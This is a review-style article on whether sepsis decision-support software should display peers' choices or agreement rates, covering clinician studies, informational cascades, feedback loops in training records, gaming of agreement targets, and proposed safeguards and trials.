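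Participants disagreed about whether they wanted to see other clinicians' choices. Four were reassured that their decisions looked sensible. Three worried that the chart would steer novices towards errors common among less experienced clinicians, and one of them was "highly suspect of what other people do". The three who worried were all attending physicians with at least five years in intensive care, and none of the four who felt reassured had more than ten. Seven people are too few to establish that experience explains the difference.

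The physician who distrusted other people's choices suggested that software could win clinicians over by showing that it matched their own past decisions 95 percent of the time. It could then act overnight without waking them. Using a clinician's own decisions would avoid the problem of copying less skilled colleagues. However, the agreement rate would still come mostly from easy decisions, and the remaining 5 percent might include those that most needed the physician's judgment.

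The chart also contributed to a change of treatment. One attending planned to restart a vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was low and falling, but gave fluid instead after noticing that "very few people" had restarted one. The software also recommended fluid, so the physician had two reasons to switch. Most attendings who saw this patient without advice chose fluid too. The original plan was still defensible, because the clinicians who had treated the real patient increased the vasopressor and nobody knows which treatment was better.

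Sivaraman and colleagues acknowledge that they combined estimated values and colour-coded frequencies in one chart to keep the sessions manageable. We therefore cannot tell how much each contributed to the chart's effect. Researchers could separate the two effects by showing some clinicians only the values, some only the frequencies, some both and some neither.

### Other clinicians' choices without outcomes

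One display in the later think-aloud study with 25 critical care fellows came closer to this. It summarised what clinicians had done for the 100 most similar patients, separately for fluid and vasopressors, and indicated whether more than 60 percent of those clinicians had made the same choice. It did not include outcomes.

Some physicians used the display to confirm a plan. One felt "a little reassurance" on learning that most clinicians had also withheld fluid. Others used it to choose between plans. For a woman in her 80s with low blood pressure, many physicians were weighing fluid against a vasopressor, and all those who saw that most clinicians had given no vasopressor chose fluid. At most six physicians saw this display for her, so the pattern could be a coincidence. It is still worrying, because clinicians who withhold a vasopressor do not necessarily favor fluid, and fluid could have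 left her needing a ventilator. The clinician who treated the real patient gave diuretics to remove fluid.

Another physician decided to start a vasopressor later than planned, to match the consensus, and described the later start as what "the AI recommended", although the display showed only what clinicians usually did. Sivaraman and colleagues note that physicians could take the most common action as a recommendation.

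Physicians did not always defer to the majority. One thought the clinicians in the records had felt they had to act when waiting would have been enough. When the display showed no consensus, another concluded that there was "probably not one right answer" and that it was best to choose a treatment and go ahead. Showing a lack of consensus may be the most useful thing such a display can do for a physician, because it doesn't make any choice look better than the evidence allows.

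Sivaraman and colleagues also recorded four cases in which physicians rejected their own plan after seeing that very few clinicians had followed it. The researchers consider this promising because physicians who doubt their first plan may be more willing to consider alternatives. But the study did not score the decisions, so it cannot show whether the rejected plans were good or bad.

### Colleagues' doses and the AI's doses

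In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran and colleagues directly compared the influence of peers and AI. Each of the 86 intensive care doctors completed four practice cases and then prescribed hourly doses of fluid and vasopressor in 12 more. In some cases they saw only the patient's data. In others they also saw the doses that clinicians had given to patients in the same state, the AI Clinician's recommended doses, or the AI's doses with an explanation.

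Different doctors saw the same patient with different information, so the researchers could calculate how far each patient's average dose shifted from the dose doctors chose when they saw only the patient's data.

| Information added | Shift in fluid (mL per hour) | p | Shift in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' doses | 70 | 0.872 | 0.04 | 0.201 |
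| AI's doses | 90 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| AI's doses with explanation | 85 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The 70 mL shift may consist largely of chance differences between groups of doctors, which could explain why it is far from significant while the 90 mL shift is clearly significant. The researchers ignored the direction of each shift, so 50 mL more and 50 mL less both counted as 50. Two groups of doctors will usually choose somewhat different average doses even if they have the same information, so shifts calculated this way will average more than zero even if the added information has no effect.

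Nagendran and colleagues concluded that the AI's suggestions influenced doctors more than peers' suggestions did. This is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it, because the researchers compared each kind of information with no information and did not report a direct test of peers against AI. They also did not adjust for multiple comparisons.

More importantly, colleagues' doses were probably closer to what the doctors would have given anyway. For example, a doctor might plan to give 200 mL when colleagues typically gave 220 mL and the AI recommends 400 mL. Moving halfway towards colleagues would change the dose by 10 mL, while moving halfway towards the AI would change it by 100 mL, even though the weight of advice is 0.5 in both cases.

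The AI's recommendation was also a single dose of each drug, whereas the peer display plotted the whole range of doses that clinicians had given, in which a doctor can find support for many different doses. The peer doses came from Boston hospitals between 2001 and 2012, and doctors might respond differently to the recent choices of people they work with.

Doctors' prescriptions varied less from one another when the displayed dose was lower than their usual dose, but varied more when it was higher. A hospital that displays colleagues' doses to make prescribing more consistent could therefore make it less consistent for some patients.

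The same group later studied how a person at the bedside could influence doctors' responses to AI. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, 38 physicians treated simulated patients, and a researcher played the nurse. In one case per physician, the software gave unsafe advice and the nurse tried three times, following a script, to change the physician's mind about whether to stop it. The nurse failed 95 percent of the time, but two physicians who had intended to stop the unsafe advice let it go ahead after the nurse spoke to them.

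Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, examined where physicians looked in the same simulations. The 19 physicians with usable recordings looked at the AI's screen more often after unsafe advice, but they did not look more often at its explanations or at the patient's chart or monitor. Physicians might likewise not read an agreement statistic when it would be most useful. The simulations did not display colleagues' doses, so they cannot show whether such displays influence doctors.

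### Where a displayed rate could mislead

The best-supported risk is that physicians will treat a popular choice as the right one. The think-aloud studies provide direct evidence of this, but only from a few people, such as the attending who dropped the vasopressor. Popularity is a particularly poor guide in complex cases. In the 2026 randomised experiment, fewer than half of the decisions physicians made without advice were among those specialists rated best.

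In the same experiment, some physicians saw a list of treatments to avoid. When the list included good treatments, 4.1 percent of physicians chose a listed treatment, compared with 15.5 percent without advice (p = 0.015), Sivaraman and colleagues report. A label such as "chosen by 3 percent of clinicians" might discourage physicians in a similar way, but this is an inference, because the software picked the listed treatments for their estimated death rates, not their popularity.

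The idea that clinicians anchor on colleagues' choices is also mostly an inference. The pathology experts moved towards an AI program's estimates even when their own were better, but Nagendran and colleagues found no clear movement after doctors saw colleagues' doses. A statement such as "most clinicians gave 500 mL" could anchor doctors more strongly than a plot of many doses.

A percentage on the screen may rest on only a few patients, which makes it look more precise than it is. In the study with 25 fellows, Sivaraman and colleagues withheld any recommendation for a treatment that fewer than 10 of the 100 most similar patients had received. This is a sensible precaution, but it frustrated one physician, who said that the display "never really provided an answer".

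It also did not prevent misunderstanding. Another physician wanted to stop fluid and give diuretics. After selecting this plan on the screen, the physician remarked that "pretty much nobody did that" and looked for another way to deal with the excess fluid. The physician took the low count as a reason to doubt the plan, when it meant that the software had too few examples to judge the plan.

Displaying an agreement rate may also make physicians reluctant to disagree. Given the experiments with mock jurors, physicians have reason to worry about how others will later judge a decision to reject a recommendation, and that judgment might be harsher if the record also showed that 85 percent of colleagues had accepted it. However, no experiment has tested whether displaying the rate makes physicians less likely to disagree. Participants in the think-aloud studies criticised the majority freely,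 but they were talking to researchers about patients who had finished treatment long before.

The evidence is mixed on whether less experienced clinicians are more susceptible. In the simulation, the nurse persuaded two physicians to accept unsafe advice, and both were junior. But about half of the 38 physicians were junior, so two picked at random would both be junior roughly a quarter of the time. Junior physicians also asked for a second opinion more often than senior ones (70 percent compared with 28 percent), which could protect their patients from bad advice.

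Nagendran and colleagues found no association between doctors' years of experience and how closely they followed the AI's fluid doses. More experienced doctors followed its vasopressor doses very slightly more closely (p = 0.047), but the researchers did not treat this as meaningful. Doctors in training rated the idea of seeing colleagues' and AI doses together as more useful than consultants did (2.98 compared with 2.39 out of 5). They may therefore consult such a display more often, but they would not necessarily follow it more closely. The physician who gave up the vasopressor in the 2023 study had at least five years of intensive care experience.

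### When information from colleagues helps

Clinicians can make better decisions after learning what their colleagues think. In *The reduction of race and gender bias in clinical treatment recommendations* (Centola, Guilbeault and colleagues, 2021), 840 clinicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain. The patient was either a white man or a Black woman, played by actors who followed the same script. The clinicians estimated the patient's risk of a serious heart problem within 30 days and chose one of four treatments. The best estimate of the risk was 16 percent, and guidelines favoured sending the patient to an emergency department.

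Clinicians answered three times. Some worked alone. Others belonged to anonymous networks of 40 and, before their second and third answers, saw the average risk estimate of the four colleagues the researchers had connected them to.

At first, 22 percent of clinicians chose the recommended treatment for the white man and 14 percent chose it for the Black woman. In the networks, the share who chose it for her rose to 27 percent, and the final answers did not differ significantly between the two patients. Clinicians who worked alone did not improve significantly, so having more time to think does not explain the change.

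This is good evidence that colleagues can help, but clinicians saw an average estimate of risk, which is very different from an agreement rate. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. If four colleagues estimate a 16 percent risk at 5, 10, 20 and 35 percent, they are wrong by 10 percentage points on average, but their average estimate of 17.5 percent is wrong by only 1.5 points. The most popular treatment lacks this advantage, because counting votes does not cancel out a mistake that most people share.

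Showing the most popular treatment could have made decisions worse. At the start, the recommended treatment had only 14 percent of the choices for one patient and 22 percent for the other. With four options, the most popular one must have at least 25 percent, so another treatment was more popular in each case.

*Experimental Evidence for Structured Information-Sharing Networks Reducing Medical Errors* used the same approach in a larger experiment, with 2,941 clinicians and seven written cases. The researchers again showed average probability estimates and hid colleagues' treatment choices. They expected the networks to help more when clinicians were less certain, but did not test this. Every case had a correct answer based on guidelines or research, and clinicians earned more money the closer they got to it. Sepsis physicians in such a network could exchange estimates of how likely a patient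 is to respond to fluid and check them later, but they could not check in the same way whether fluid had been better than norepinephrine.

Comparison with colleagues has also reduced unnecessary antibiotic prescribing. In an American primary care trial, clinicians received regular messages on whether they were among the best performers, those who least often prescribed antibiotics for illnesses that antibiotics do not cure, such as colds. The comparison used a validated standard of good practice. Comparing clinicians with the average could have backfired, because those who overprescribed in a region where everyone did so would have learned that this was normal. In sepsis, hospitals could make a similar comparison for steps supported by strong evidence, such as prompt antibiotics for septic shock, but they have no comparable standard for choosing between fluid and norepinephrine in a complex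 case.

### Accuracy on similar past cases

Where right answers exist, software can show how often it was right in similar cases instead of how often clinicians agreed with it. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026) summarises a controlled study in which 272 participants were told about an AI's performance in one of five ways. Telling them its overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but telling them how it had performed on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was confident but wrong.

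A hypothetical example shows why overall accuracy and accuracy by case type can affect decisions so differently. A program is right in 95 percent of common cases and 45 percent of unusual ones, and one case in ten is unusual, so its overall accuracy is 90 percent. A physician who is right 80 percent of the time in both kinds of case, and knows only the program's overall accuracy, does best by always following it, and will be right 90 percent of the time. An equally accurate physician who knows the program's accuracy for each kind of case can follow it in common cases and decide alone in unusual ones, and will be right 93.5 percent of the time (0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 80).

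The summary's abstract does not give the occupations of the 272 participants, so the result may not apply to physicians, who can weigh the program's record against their own knowledge. Participants made better decisions but did not report understanding the AI any better. The researchers suggest that people learn when to rely on a program by seeing how it performs rather than from explanations.

An earlier experiment outside medicine suggests the same thing. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), people predicted incomes and classified biographies with help from an AI. Those who saw which features had influenced its prediction tended to rely on it more, whether it was right or wrong. Those who saw similar past examples relied on it more when it was right, without becoming less accurate when it was wrong. Sivaraman and colleagues point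 out that these examples also showed whether the AI had been correct, so the benefit may have come from seeing its track record rather than from the examples themselves.

Sepsis software has no such track record to display. Its makers could ask specialists to score treatments in advance, as five specialists did for the six cases in the 2026 experiment, and then show physicians how the software's advice scored in similar cases. This would be practical only for a limited set of cases, because scoring all 25 of the AI Clinician's actions in each of its 750 patient states would require 18,750 ratings from each specialist.

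Sivaraman and colleagues suggest the simpler step of flagging complex cases on the screen and presenting the advice for them differently. Their software's estimated advantage over clinicians disappeared in some groups of complex patients, so a flag would warn physicians that the advice was less dependable, regardless of what other clinicians had chosen. The flag would still rely on estimates from old records, and nobody has tested whether it would improve physicians' decisions.

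## How a displayed agreement rate changes later decisions and records

When a physician accepts a recommendation because the display shows a high agreement rate, that decision is also counted as agreement. If the display updates with each new decision, colleagues next see a rate that includes physicians who were influenced by the earlier rate. The rate then no longer measures how often clinicians independently choose what the software recommends.

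### The feedback loop

Suppose the software recommends norepinephrine in one patient state, and exactly half of clinicians would give it without advice. Once the screen shows what colleagues chose, 30 percent of clinicians follow the majority and the other 70 percent still decide for themselves. Two hospitals install this software, and each hospital's display starts with the first ten decisions made there. By chance, six of the ten match the recommendation at the first hospital and four at the second.

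| Next 100 decisions | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the screen | 6 in 10 | 4 in 10 |
| Matches among the 70 who decide alone | 35 | 35 |
| Matches among the 30 who follow the majority | 30 | 0 |
| New agreement rate | 65% | 35% |

The screens now show about 65 and 35 percent, so the followers make the same choices again and the gap persists. A manager who compared the hospitals would probably conclude that only staff at the first hospital trust the software, even though independent judgement is the same at both. After ten decisions, chance alone would put two such hospitals on opposite sides of 50 percent more than a quarter of the time.

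If *a* is the unaided agreement and *f* is the share of clinicians who follow the majority, the agreement rate settles at

(1 − f)a + f if the screen shows a majority for the recommendation

(1 − f)a if it shows a majority against

Either result can sustain itself as long as the first is above 50 percent and the second is below it. When *f* is 30 percent, this holds for any unaided agreement between about 29 and 71 percent. Software that 65 percent of clinicians would agree with unaided could therefore remain at 45.5 percent agreement if early agreement was low. If 95 percent agreed unaided, the majority could not flip in this way.

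The 30 percent figure is an assumption, and probably a high one. *How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours* combined 116 randomised trials that used colleagues' behaviour or opinions to influence health care workers, and found an average improvement of 0.08 standard deviations. If half of clinicians already make a particular choice, an effect of this size would raise that share to roughly 54 percent, as if 7 percent of clinicians followed the majority. At that rate, the loop could settle on either side of 50 percent only if unaided agreement was between about 46 and 54 percent. But these trials promoted behaviour that their designers considered desirable, and clinicians may respond differently to a number on the screen during a difficult decision.

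One doctor in *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* described a "herd effect" and expected to use the program less if many others were not using it. But participants in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) relied less on an AI when they also saw second opinions from peers, whether or not the AI was right. Their reliance fell further when the peers disagreed more with the AI. Showing colleagues' choices will therefore not always increase agreement.

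### Informational cascades

Copying can be sensible for each person and still lead a group to the wrong choice. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) studied what they called informational cascades, in which people do best to copy those before them regardless of their own information.

In their simplest model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally good or bad for all of them. Each person has a private clue that is right with probability *p*, which is the same for everyone, and sees what earlier people did but not their clues.

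Physicians in this position might be choosing in turn between norepinephrine and fluid. The first follows their own clue. The second makes the same choice if their clue agrees, and picks at random if it doesn't, because the evidence is then balanced. If both choose norepinephrine, the third should too, even with a clue that favours fluid, because the two earlier choices outweigh one clue. The fourth physician therefore learns nothing new from the third choice and copies it, as does everyone after them.

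The probability of ending up in the correct cascade is

p(p + 1) ÷ 2(1 − p + p²)

If each physician's clue is right 70 percent of the time, the cascade settles on the right answer about 75 percent of the time. If 11 physicians decided independently, their majority would be right about 92 percent of the time. The cascade does worse because it reflects only the first few physicians' clues, however many physicians join later.

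Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that people need only a running total of adoptions minus rejections, not a record of each earlier choice. A physician could calculate that total from an agreement rate and the number of decisions it covers.

Tonsillectomy is one proposed example of a cascade. Surgeons performed it on millions of children without controlled studies to support it. In 1938, some English regions had half the national rate and others had three times as much as the national rate, and only differences in medical opinion seemed to explain this. The pattern fits a cascade, but shared training or local customs could also have produced it.

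Clinical work differs from the model in several ways. Patients differ, so a colleague's choice for one patient may be a poor guide to the next. Bikhchandani and colleagues expect cascades to start later and less often when the right choice varies from person to person. Clinicians can also explain their reasons at handover, which gives colleagues information that the choice alone would not. In the example of the two hospitals, 70 percent of clinicians always use their own judgement, so agreement settles at 65 percent instead of 100.

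Other differences between the model and clinical practice could make the problem worse. People in the model know that those before them may have been copying, but a physician who reads "65 percent agree" may assume that those clinicians judged independently. In the model, even a little new public information, such as a small trial, can break a cascade. Fear of blame, which the model leaves out, could keep clinicians with the majority even after such a trial.

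Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated a related loop with 400 artificial users who could solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or check it first. When users learned only from one another's experiences, their trust converged but overreliance did not rise. In another version, seeing others accept answers unchecked made doing the same more attractive. As this social influence grew stronger, the share of checked answers fell from 29 to 0.2 percent and an index of overreliance rose from 0.30 to 0.52.

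Letting users see each other's checking reversed the collapse, while making checks easier helped only slightly. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because Biswas set visible checking to have more than three times the influence of unchecked use. A hospital could still try this by showing clinicians how often their colleagues re-examined patients before deciding.

### Contamination of training records

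Software recommendations also influence later software through hospital records. A dose that a physician gave because the software recommended it looks the same in the record as one the physician chose alone, unless the hospital labels it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a model feedback loop, in which the data used to train or validate a model depend on decisions based on its earlier predictions.

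Showing clinicians an algorithm's recommendations can distort the validation of its successor. Suppose clinicians originally matched a recommendation in half of cases, and switched to it in 30 percent of the rest once they saw it, raising agreement to 65 percent. A developer then builds a successor that makes the same recommendation and tests it on the new records. Because no clinician has seen the successor's advice, the developer reports the 65 percent as unaided agreement, although 15 of those percentage points came from clinicians switching after they saw the predecessor's recommendation.

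The records also contain less evidence about the alternative, because clinicians now depart from the recommendation in 35 of every 100 decisions, down from 50. The AI Clinician's developers let the software choose only among fairly common actions. Developers who do the same might eventually exclude a treatment mainly because earlier software had led clinicians to use it less.

In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated a feedback loop for a model that predicts death, using records of about 31,000 intensive care stays, roughly 10 percent of which ended in death. In their scenario, the model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, the clinician believes it and gives only palliative care, and the patient dies. The record appears to confirm the prediction, and the next version of the model is trained on it.

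If clinicians adopted every prediction, the false positive rate, the share of survivors the model predicted would die, started at 20 percent and rose with each update. In one test, a standard accuracy measure, the area under the curve (AUC), did not reveal this increase. AUC measures how often the model ranks patients who die above those who survive, and that ranking hardly changed while the model classified more and more survivors as likely to die.

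The loop was weaker when clinicians followed the model only some of the time, and when developers retrained it on all the records, including those from before deployment, rather than only the past year's. Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis. They assumed that every false prediction a clinician adopted would lead to a death, but patients who receive the wrong dose of fluid often survive.

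In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe how a feedback loop can also make a useful model look inaccurate. A model might predict that a patient's blood pressure will fall, and clinicians might prevent the fall by treating the patient early. The prediction then appears wrong in the records. If developers retrain the model on such cases, it may learn that these patients are safe without treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how consistently clinicians follow the model's advice, because a model that seems to become less accurate while clinicians act on it may be working as intended. This is a good use of agreement data, and it requires no claim about whether clinicians trust the model.

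In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained a program to describe chest X-rays, then trained each new version only on reports written by the previous one. After four generations, the share of reports that declared no acute findings despite serious disease had risen from 13.3 to 40.3 percent. In related experiments on text and images, mixing in real data slowed the decline, but adding more synthetic data did not prevent it.

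Sepsis records would probably deteriorate much more slowly than the reports in this experiment, because physicians treating sepsis still make most decisions themselves and often change the advice they receive. The later versions in the experiment learned from no human-written reports. The experiment still gives developers a reason to keep some records that earlier software did not influence.

Software can also learn directly from whether clinicians accept its advice. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), who work for a company that develops such software, give a hypothetical example in *Learning from Disagreement*. Experienced internists override a recommendation for a heart failure drug 15 percent of the time, while newly trained nurse practitioners override it 80 percent of the time, mostly because they have never started the drug themselves. Software that treated every override as evidence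 against the drug might stop recommending it. Overrides would then fall because the advice had disappeared, and no further overrides could reveal the mistake.

To remedy this, Singh and colleagues propose giving more weight to clinicians whom the system estimates to be more capable. But that estimate depends partly on how well the system's own model of good treatment predicts each clinician's choices, so a skilled clinician who often disagrees with the model could lose influence. The researchers recognise this circularity and propose checking the model against patients' outcomes, which is difficult even for the chronic diseases they discuss and would be harder in sepsis.

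### Agreement as a management target

A hospital might take low agreement as a sign of poor adoption and ask managers to raise it, or a contract might pay the vendor a bonus when agreement reaches 80 percent. Both give people a reason to raise the agreement rate without improving care.

The easiest way to raise an agreement rate is to add trivial recommendations. If software gives advice on 100 difficult decisions a week and clinicians' decisions match it half the time, the agreement rate is 50 percent. If the vendor then added 400 weekly recommendations to continue stable patients' current treatment, and clinicians' decisions matched 95 percent of those, the rate would rise to 86 percent (430 of 500), even though clinicians handled the difficult decisions the same way as before.

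Another option is to use default settings, so that the order form already contains the recommended dose or lists it first. This doesn't always work. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* describes a set of prompts for treating older adults with diabetes, including a list with the preferred drugs at the top. Adherence to the guideline rose by about five percentage points in a pilot at two clinics, but the full randomised trial found no effect.

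Managers can also make overrides laborious. In *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians Avoid Unsafe Opioid*, one group of clinicians had to type a reason, visible in the patient's record, whenever they prescribed an opioid for acute pain. Safe-prescribing guidelines justified the extra work in that trial. A sepsis program might require a similar explanation from anyone who gave fluid instead of the recommended norepinephrine. If a third of the clinicians who would have overridden the recommendation accepted it to save time, agreement would rise from 50 to 67 percent, even though some of them might be giving up the better treatment.

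These are predictions from incentives, not documented cases of manipulation. A hospital could guard against such manipulation by choosing a fixed set of contested decisions before deployment and reporting agreement only for those, along with the number of recommendations and the time an override takes. Singh and colleagues also suggest monitoring what the software has stopped recommending. Even with these safeguards, a high agreement rate would not be a good target, because clinicians should reject bad advice.

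### Safeguards and their costs

Suppose clinicians record a first choice before they see the advice. A 20-bed unit with a new recommendation for each patient every four hours would need 120 first choices a day, which would take an hour at 30 seconds each. Asking for a first choice in a random tenth of cases would take six minutes a day and still provide about 360 a month. However, displaying an agreement rate could make first choices drift faster toward the software's usual advice.

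A comparison group without advice makes that drift visible. The group should consist of whole units, because a physician who sees the recommendations on Monday may remember them when working without them on Tuesday. Staff who move between units will still bring some of the software's influence with them. If the advice is good, patients in the comparison group miss its benefits, though nobody has yet shown that sepsis recommendations help patients. The group's records would also give developers a continuing supply of decisions that the software did not influence.

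An easier measure is to freeze the baseline by calculating agreement only from records made before deployment. This breaks the loop because decisions made after clinicians see the figure can't affect it. Developers can also run a new version of the software on the same records to get a new baseline. But practice changes, and after a major trial or guideline the screen might show what clinicians did before the new evidence or advice, so the display should include the dates of the records. It should also include the number of decisions, because a majority that arose by chance among only ten decisions would remain in a frozen baseline indefinitely.

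Hospitals can also wait until after the decision to show the statistics. Bikhchandani and colleagues similarly advise withholding the first doctor's opinion from the second, and note that a group may do better if early choices stay hidden for a while. In sepsis, a delay of a few minutes would not be enough, because the same patient needs another decision four hours later. In *Peer Comparison or Guideline-Based Feedback and Postsurgery Opioid Prescriptions*, surgeons received emails comparing their prescribing over the previous month with that of their peers. A monthly report on sepsis would separate the figure from individual decisions, though clinicians could still learn what the majority does. It also would not help a physician who wants to know, during a difficult case, whether colleagues are divided.

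Safety staff need the statistics sooner to investigate a sudden rise in rejected advice. A small team could do this without showing the rate to everyone who prescribes. The team would need time to review charts, and managers would have to avoid using its figures to rank clinicians. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns against judging competence from how quickly clinicians respond or how they correct software, because fatigue and difficult cases affect both.

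To protect later training data, each record should include which software version made the recommendation, when the clinician saw it, and any choice the clinician made before seeing it. *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (2026) proposes labelling AI-influenced records this way and pausing retraining when there are too many of them. It found no hospital system that does this, and notes that clinicians may feel watched and that the right threshold for pausing is hard to set.

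Developers must also decide what to do with the labelled records. In Adam and colleagues' simulation, the most effective of three methods was to drop every new case in which the model had predicted death. But dropping every decision that matched a sepsis recommendation would leave only the disagreements, and the next model might learn that clinicians almost never choose what its predecessor recommended. Records from the comparison group avoid this problem because they include both matching and non-matching decisions.

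If a hospital can adopt only one of these measures, a frozen baseline is probably the best choice for the display. But the hospital needs a comparison group to measure the software's influence.

### A trial of a live display

No published trial appears to have tested showing clinicians a live agreement rate during patient care. The closest experiment is *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, in which seeing the doses other doctors had prescribed did not clearly change participants' prescriptions. Those doses came from old records, so one participant's choices could not affect what the next one saw.

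Researchers could first test the loop safely with written cases, randomly assigning clinicians to many separate groups that see the same cases and the same software advice. Some groups would see no agreement rate, some a fixed one, and some a live one calculated from their own members' earlier decisions. Specialists would score the possible treatments beforehand, as they did for Sivaraman and colleagues.

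The key result would be how much agreement rates vary between groups. A frozen rate can raise or lower average agreement but should affect every group similarly, whereas a live rate can make similar groups diverge. With unaided agreement of 50 percent and 100 decisions per group, chance alone would give the groups' rates a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. If 30 percent of clinicians followed the majority, so that about half of the groups settled near 65 percent and half near 35 percent, the standard deviation would be about 16 points. If only 7 percent did, it would be about 6 points, and the researchers would need far more groups to distinguish it from chance.

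If the live display did not worsen decisions in the written cases, a hospital trial could follow. It would randomly assign whole intensive care units to advice alone, advice with a frozen rate, or advice with a live rate, and keep some units without advice. Clinicians would record a first choice for a random sample of decisions. The main outcome should be survival or recovery, compared between all patients in each set of units. An independent safety team should be able to turn off the display if clinicians began switching to treatments that specialists considered harmful.
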